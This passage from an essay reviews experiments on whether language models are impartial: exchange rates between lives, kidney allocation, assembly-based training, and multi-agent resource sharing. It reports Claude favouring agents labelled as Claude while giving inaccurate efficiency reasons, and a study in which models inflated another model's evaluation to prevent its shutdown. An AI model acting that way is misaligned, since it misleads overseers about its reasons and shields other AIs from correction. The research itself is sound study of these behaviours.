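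A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, tried several other wordings and found that the estimated rates changed greatly. His experiments suggest that models may read the original question as asking which of two pieces of news would be more welcome. The original wording encourages this reading because it describes the options as "observations about the state of the world".

If a model compares the outcomes as pieces of news, its answer depends on what it would otherwise have expected. If it assumes that American patients usually receive treatment anyway, a report that some of them survived is less surprising than a report that patients survived in a country with few hospitals. The model could then prefer the second report without being willing to let any American die. Anonymity requires everything except the distribution of welfare to stay the same, and a question that doesn't specify what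 would otherwise happen does not guarantee this.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affected the answers. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, rephrased the request and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But these checks mostly preserve the ambiguity that Nostalgebraist identified, since translating a question about news into French, for example, still leaves it a question about news.

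Two sets of utilities can also be highly correlated across many outcomes and still imply very different exchange rates. In the example with a slope of 0.5, halving the difference in utility between a Japanese and an American life from 1.15 to 0.575 reduces the rate from ten to about three. This change in utility is small, since utilities range from roughly −3 to 3.

The best reply to Järviniemi is another of the paper's experiments, in which models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so their utilities predict more than one-letter answers. But choosing a painting is very different from allocating medical care, and we would need to observe a model allocating care before we could say how it trades lives.

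### Letting the model reason first

In the same discussion, Mazeika said that letting models write out their reasoning before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He suggested thinking of the two sets of results as "system 1 vs system 2 values", after psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slow, deliberate ones.

This greatly affects how worrying the original rates are. A model that makes serious decisions about people's lives will probably reason first, because reasoning improves its performance on most tasks. Armies and hospitals might sometimes need an immediate decision and use cheaper models that do not reason, but reasoning already costs little compared with what is at stake in such decisions.

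Rates "much closer to 1" may still differ from 1, and a small bias matters if a system makes millions of decisions. It is also unclear why reasoning moves the rates closer to 1. The model may work out that nationality is irrelevant, much as Hume's judge corrects for distance, or it may recognise that it is being tested for bias and give the answer its developers would want. In either case, its considered choices would be more impartial than its quick ones, and the difference would show up when the model did not notice that nationality, race or sex was influencing it.

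### Newer models and different names for the same people

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise on newer models, using a similar method. According to *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, which reposts the results, only one of the models he tested, apparently a version of xAI's Grok 4, was approximately egalitarian across race and sex. GPT-4o was therefore not the only model with unequal rates, although the objections to the original questions also apply to the rerun.

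The rerun also showed a large difference between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people. If a model's valuation changes with the name, its answers cannot depend only on how much weight it gives to these people's welfare. They may partly reflect how friendly or hostile each term usually is in its training texts.

Researchers could check all the exchange rates by asking about men and women, then about fathers and mothers, and seeing whether the rates stay the same. They could also compare groups that nobody has strong feelings about, such as people with brown eyes and people with blue eyes. If the rates changed with the tone of the description, that would be evidence of a bias towards certain words. Such a bias could still cause unequal treatment, because real requests also contain loaded words, but removing it might require different training from removing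 a preference for one nationality.

### When a model could toss a coin

Forced choices are especially awkward in cases like Taurek's, where a person may think neither option is better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how several language models and people allocate donor kidneys. The models differed sharply from people in which patient characteristics they prioritized. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin, while people did so more readily. Training the models on a few examples often made their decisions more consistent and their indecision more like people's.

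This experiment mainly tests agreement with human judgement, which is neither negative nor positive impartiality. People may favour some patients for bad reasons, and a model that copied them would have the same bias. But offering a coin toss improves on asking only for "A" or "B", because it lets an agent express indifference between two patients who differ only in something that should not matter, such as their names.

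However, a model that never tosses a coin need not be partial. It might be indifferent between the patients and always pick the first one on the list. Researchers can detect this habit by reversing the list, but it leaves whoever is listed second with no chance of getting the kidney. As Diamond's example of the heirloom showed, one can rank the two outcomes equally and still think that a fair procedure requires a lottery.

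### Training on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. Their method was inspired by citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a political question and vote on it. For each question, they drew ten profiles from United States census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and had the language model Llama 3.3 70B play all ten citizens. In the first version of the experiment, the simulated citizens discussed the question before voting.

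The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option with a probability equal to the share of simulated citizens who voted for it. They had 15,932 questions about 373 outcomes and kept a fifth of the questions for testing.

| Version of the experiment | Agreement with the assembly's majority before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 41.7% | 79.6% |
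| Revised version | 73.2% | 90.6% |

The gain is smaller in the revised version because the model already agreed with the assembly much more often before training. The training clearly worked in both versions, and the researchers report that it also reduced the model's political bias. But each outcome appeared in an average of about 85 questions, so the test questions mostly combined familiar outcomes in new pairs. They are weaker evidence of how the model would rank outcomes that were not in its training.

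A model's agreement with an assembly of simulated citizens does not measure its impartiality. If most of the citizens cared more about Americans than about Nigerians, the training would teach the model to do the same. In Sen's terms, the assembly's impartiality is closed, because every citizen in it lives in the United States.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different language models become more similar as the models become more capable, probably because they are trained on overlapping texts. A single model that simulates ten citizens may therefore bring its own preferences into the assembly that is supposed to correct another model's preferences. Real citizens would avoid this problem, but asking them 15,932 questions would cost much more.

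### Giving up resources for another model

So far the evidence has come from questions about imaginary people. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead observed how models treat other models when helping means giving something up. The researchers work at or with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested five models in seven settings: Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

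The researchers define *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for those others' own sake. They do not claim to know whether language models have any welfare, and they measure only behaviour that looks like such regard.

In one setting, two agents share a computer cluster for a limited time. The first agent has already queued six jobs of 18 minutes each, which will occupy the cluster until the end. The second has six jobs of 3 minutes each and can't finish any of them unless the first gives up a place in the queue. Nobody tells either agent to share or to compete. The researchers ran every combination of the five models 20 times, 500 runs in all, and excluded 46 in which tampering or faults made the results unreliable.

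On average, the first agent gave up 21.9 per cent of its jobs. Grok gave up the most, 33.9 per cent, and Gemini the least, 16.4 per cent. An agent that counted every job equally would give up only one of its six jobs, or about 17 per cent, because an 18-minute place is roughly long enough for all six short jobs. Giving up more than that, as Grok did, is generous but does not make an agent more impartial.

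In the first of two similar settings, the agents shared capacity for testing software, and the second agent could accomplish eight times as much as the first agent with the same capacity. In the other setting, they shared a budget for office supplies, and the agent with the budget could pay for all eight items on the other's list by giving up one of its own six.

| Setting | Valid sessions | Measure | All pairs of models | Claude helping Claude | Claude helping other models |
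|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer cluster | 454 | Share of own jobs given up | 21.9% | 22.5% | 17.7% |
| Software tests | 500 | Sessions with any capacity given | 80.6% | 75% | 26% |
| Office supplies | 489 | Sessions with the other list paid for | 11.9% | 45% | 21.2% |

The models' willingness to give something up suggests that they put some positive weight on other agents' interests, which is one part of positive impartiality. But this willingness is hard to describe with a fixed weight like those in the model of partial concern. GPT-5.5 gave something up in 95 per cent of the sessions about software tests but in only 3 per cent of those about office supplies. The most likely explanation is that each agent in the office supplies setting had instructions to complete its own assigned purchases.

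Claude's behaviour also varied with its instructions. It almost always shared capacity when Cassel and colleagues told it that allocating capacity across all the agents was part of its role, and almost never did when they made it responsible for its own service. A company may want its purchasing agent to finish the company's purchases, so an agent that refuses to share in such a role might still rank the outcomes impartially if it had no assigned side.

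It is also unclear what the agent sacrifices. The jobs belong to whoever assigned them, so an agent that gives them up may lose no welfare of its own. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether a model gives its own welfare more weight than another's.

### Favouring one's own model family

Across all seven settings, Claude showed regard in 48 per cent of cases when the other agent was a Claude model and in 36 per cent when it was not. Gemini also favoured its own family on average, mainly in settings where it managed another agent or met one on a message board. Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other families.

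The evidence for Claude varies considerably between settings. On the computer cluster, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and agents averaged over all five models gave up less for their own kind than for others (16.3 per cent against 23.3 per cent). The difference on the software tests was large, and when they were repeated with 40 new sessions, Claude helped another Claude at a similar rate, 67.5 per cent.

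Such differences might arise because Claude models ask for help more persuasively. Cassel and colleagues ruled this out in the office-supplies setting by changing the other agent's label. Claude Opus 4.8 always held the budget, while the other agent was either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and could be labeled with either name.

| Other agent | Labelled Claude Opus 4.8 | Labelled GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
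| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 of 80 sessions (58.8%) | 12 of 80 (15.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 21 of 80 (26.3%) |

Claude gave to 55 per cent of the agents with its own name and 20.6 per cent of those with the other name. The other agent's actual model made no significant difference. Claude therefore failed this test of negative impartiality. The test is far better than the questions about lives because only the apparent beneficiary changes, while the budget, the lists and what Claude gives up by helping stay the same.

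Claude's preference for helping a model like itself is hard to justify by greater trust, because it rated the abilities of Claude and GPT-5.5 both at about 75 out of 100, and the other agent only needed to buy pens and staplers. Claude usually said that it helped a supposed Claude because doing so was efficient, and that it refused a supposed GPT-5.5 because it needed to focus on its own task, though helping was equally efficient in both cases.

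Claude also rarely acknowledges the bias in its visible explanations. Of 510 sessions in which the other agent was a Claude model, Claude admitted in 10.2 per cent that the other agent's identity influenced it, denied this in 2.7 per cent and did not mention identity in 70.6 per cent. For most of these models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may include more about the bias. Still, tests of a model's impartiality should compare its choices rather than rely on its explanations of them.

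One summary of Claude's reasoning describes both agents as "effectively me". This raises a question that does not arise with human families, which is whether two running copies of a model are one individual or two. Giving resources from one copy to the other looks like favouritism if they are two individuals, but resembles moving money between one's own pockets if they are one. Cassel and colleagues treat each copy in its own conversation as a separate possible subject of welfare, but accept that this choice is disputable. Anonymity cannot settle the question because it presupposes a list of individuals.

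The bias could also affect people. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose AI agent offers better terms to customers represented by Claude than to those represented by GPT. The agent would treat customers unequally even though its bias concerned only the models representing them.

### Size, distress and cost

Claude also voiced more concern about larger models. The researchers asked it to design experiments that might harm a model's welfare, if it had any, and each request named one of 66 models. The rank correlation between Claude's concern and the model's number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was 0.86. A model's size predicted this concern better than its ability did.

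Claude's greater concern for larger models need not be partiality. If larger models are more likely to be able to suffer, an impartial agent should worry more about mistreating them because the expected harm is greater. But if size has nothing to do with welfare, Claude is discounting small models for no good reason. Experiments on Claude's choices can't show whether size is related to welfare. The same doubt would apply to someone who cares more about dogs than about insects.

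Two other results suggest that Claude responds to how much is at stake. It was much more likely to abandon its own task for another agent that expressed severe distress than for one that expressed little. When monitoring hostile conversations, it always intervened if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number rose towards 200. An agent with positive concern for others would behave like this, but so might one that had only learned how considerate people respond to distress. The results don't show whether any concern Claude has is equal, because they don't compare different beneficiaries.

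Cassel and colleagues also describe two other experiments from 2026. In *Peer Preservation*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, for example by inflating its evaluation. This again suggests a kind of concern, but the experiment didn't test whether that concern is equal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models cooperate more with models they believe to be similar to themselves. This result bears directly on negative impartiality, and it makes Claude's bias seem less likely to be specific to one office budget scenario.

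### What a better experiment would need

A well-controlled pair of choices can show that an agent violates Anonymity, but no number of choices can prove that it satisfies the condition. A model that treats Americans and Nigerians alike may still discriminate by religion, or by a trait nobody has thought to test. Even passing every such test would not show that a model cares about anyone, since the agent that wants only paperclips would pass too.

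Researchers could test both kinds of impartiality together by letting a model with no task of its own distribute resources between two others. They could swap the names to see whether it matters who benefits, and vary the amounts to see whether the model prefers larger benefits. A third option, such as a coin toss or a statement of indifference, would distinguish a real preference from a forced one. The experiments by Cassel and colleagues come close to this design, but each session has only one possible beneficiary besides the agent that decides, so they cannot fully separate favouring one's own family from favouring one's own task.

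The resources would also have to matter to someone. The welfare at stake would be much clearer if the recipients were people, and researchers could give them small sums of real money without risking anyone's life. Researchers would still have to judge whether a model that divides ten dollars fairly between two strangers would allocate donor kidneys as fairly.
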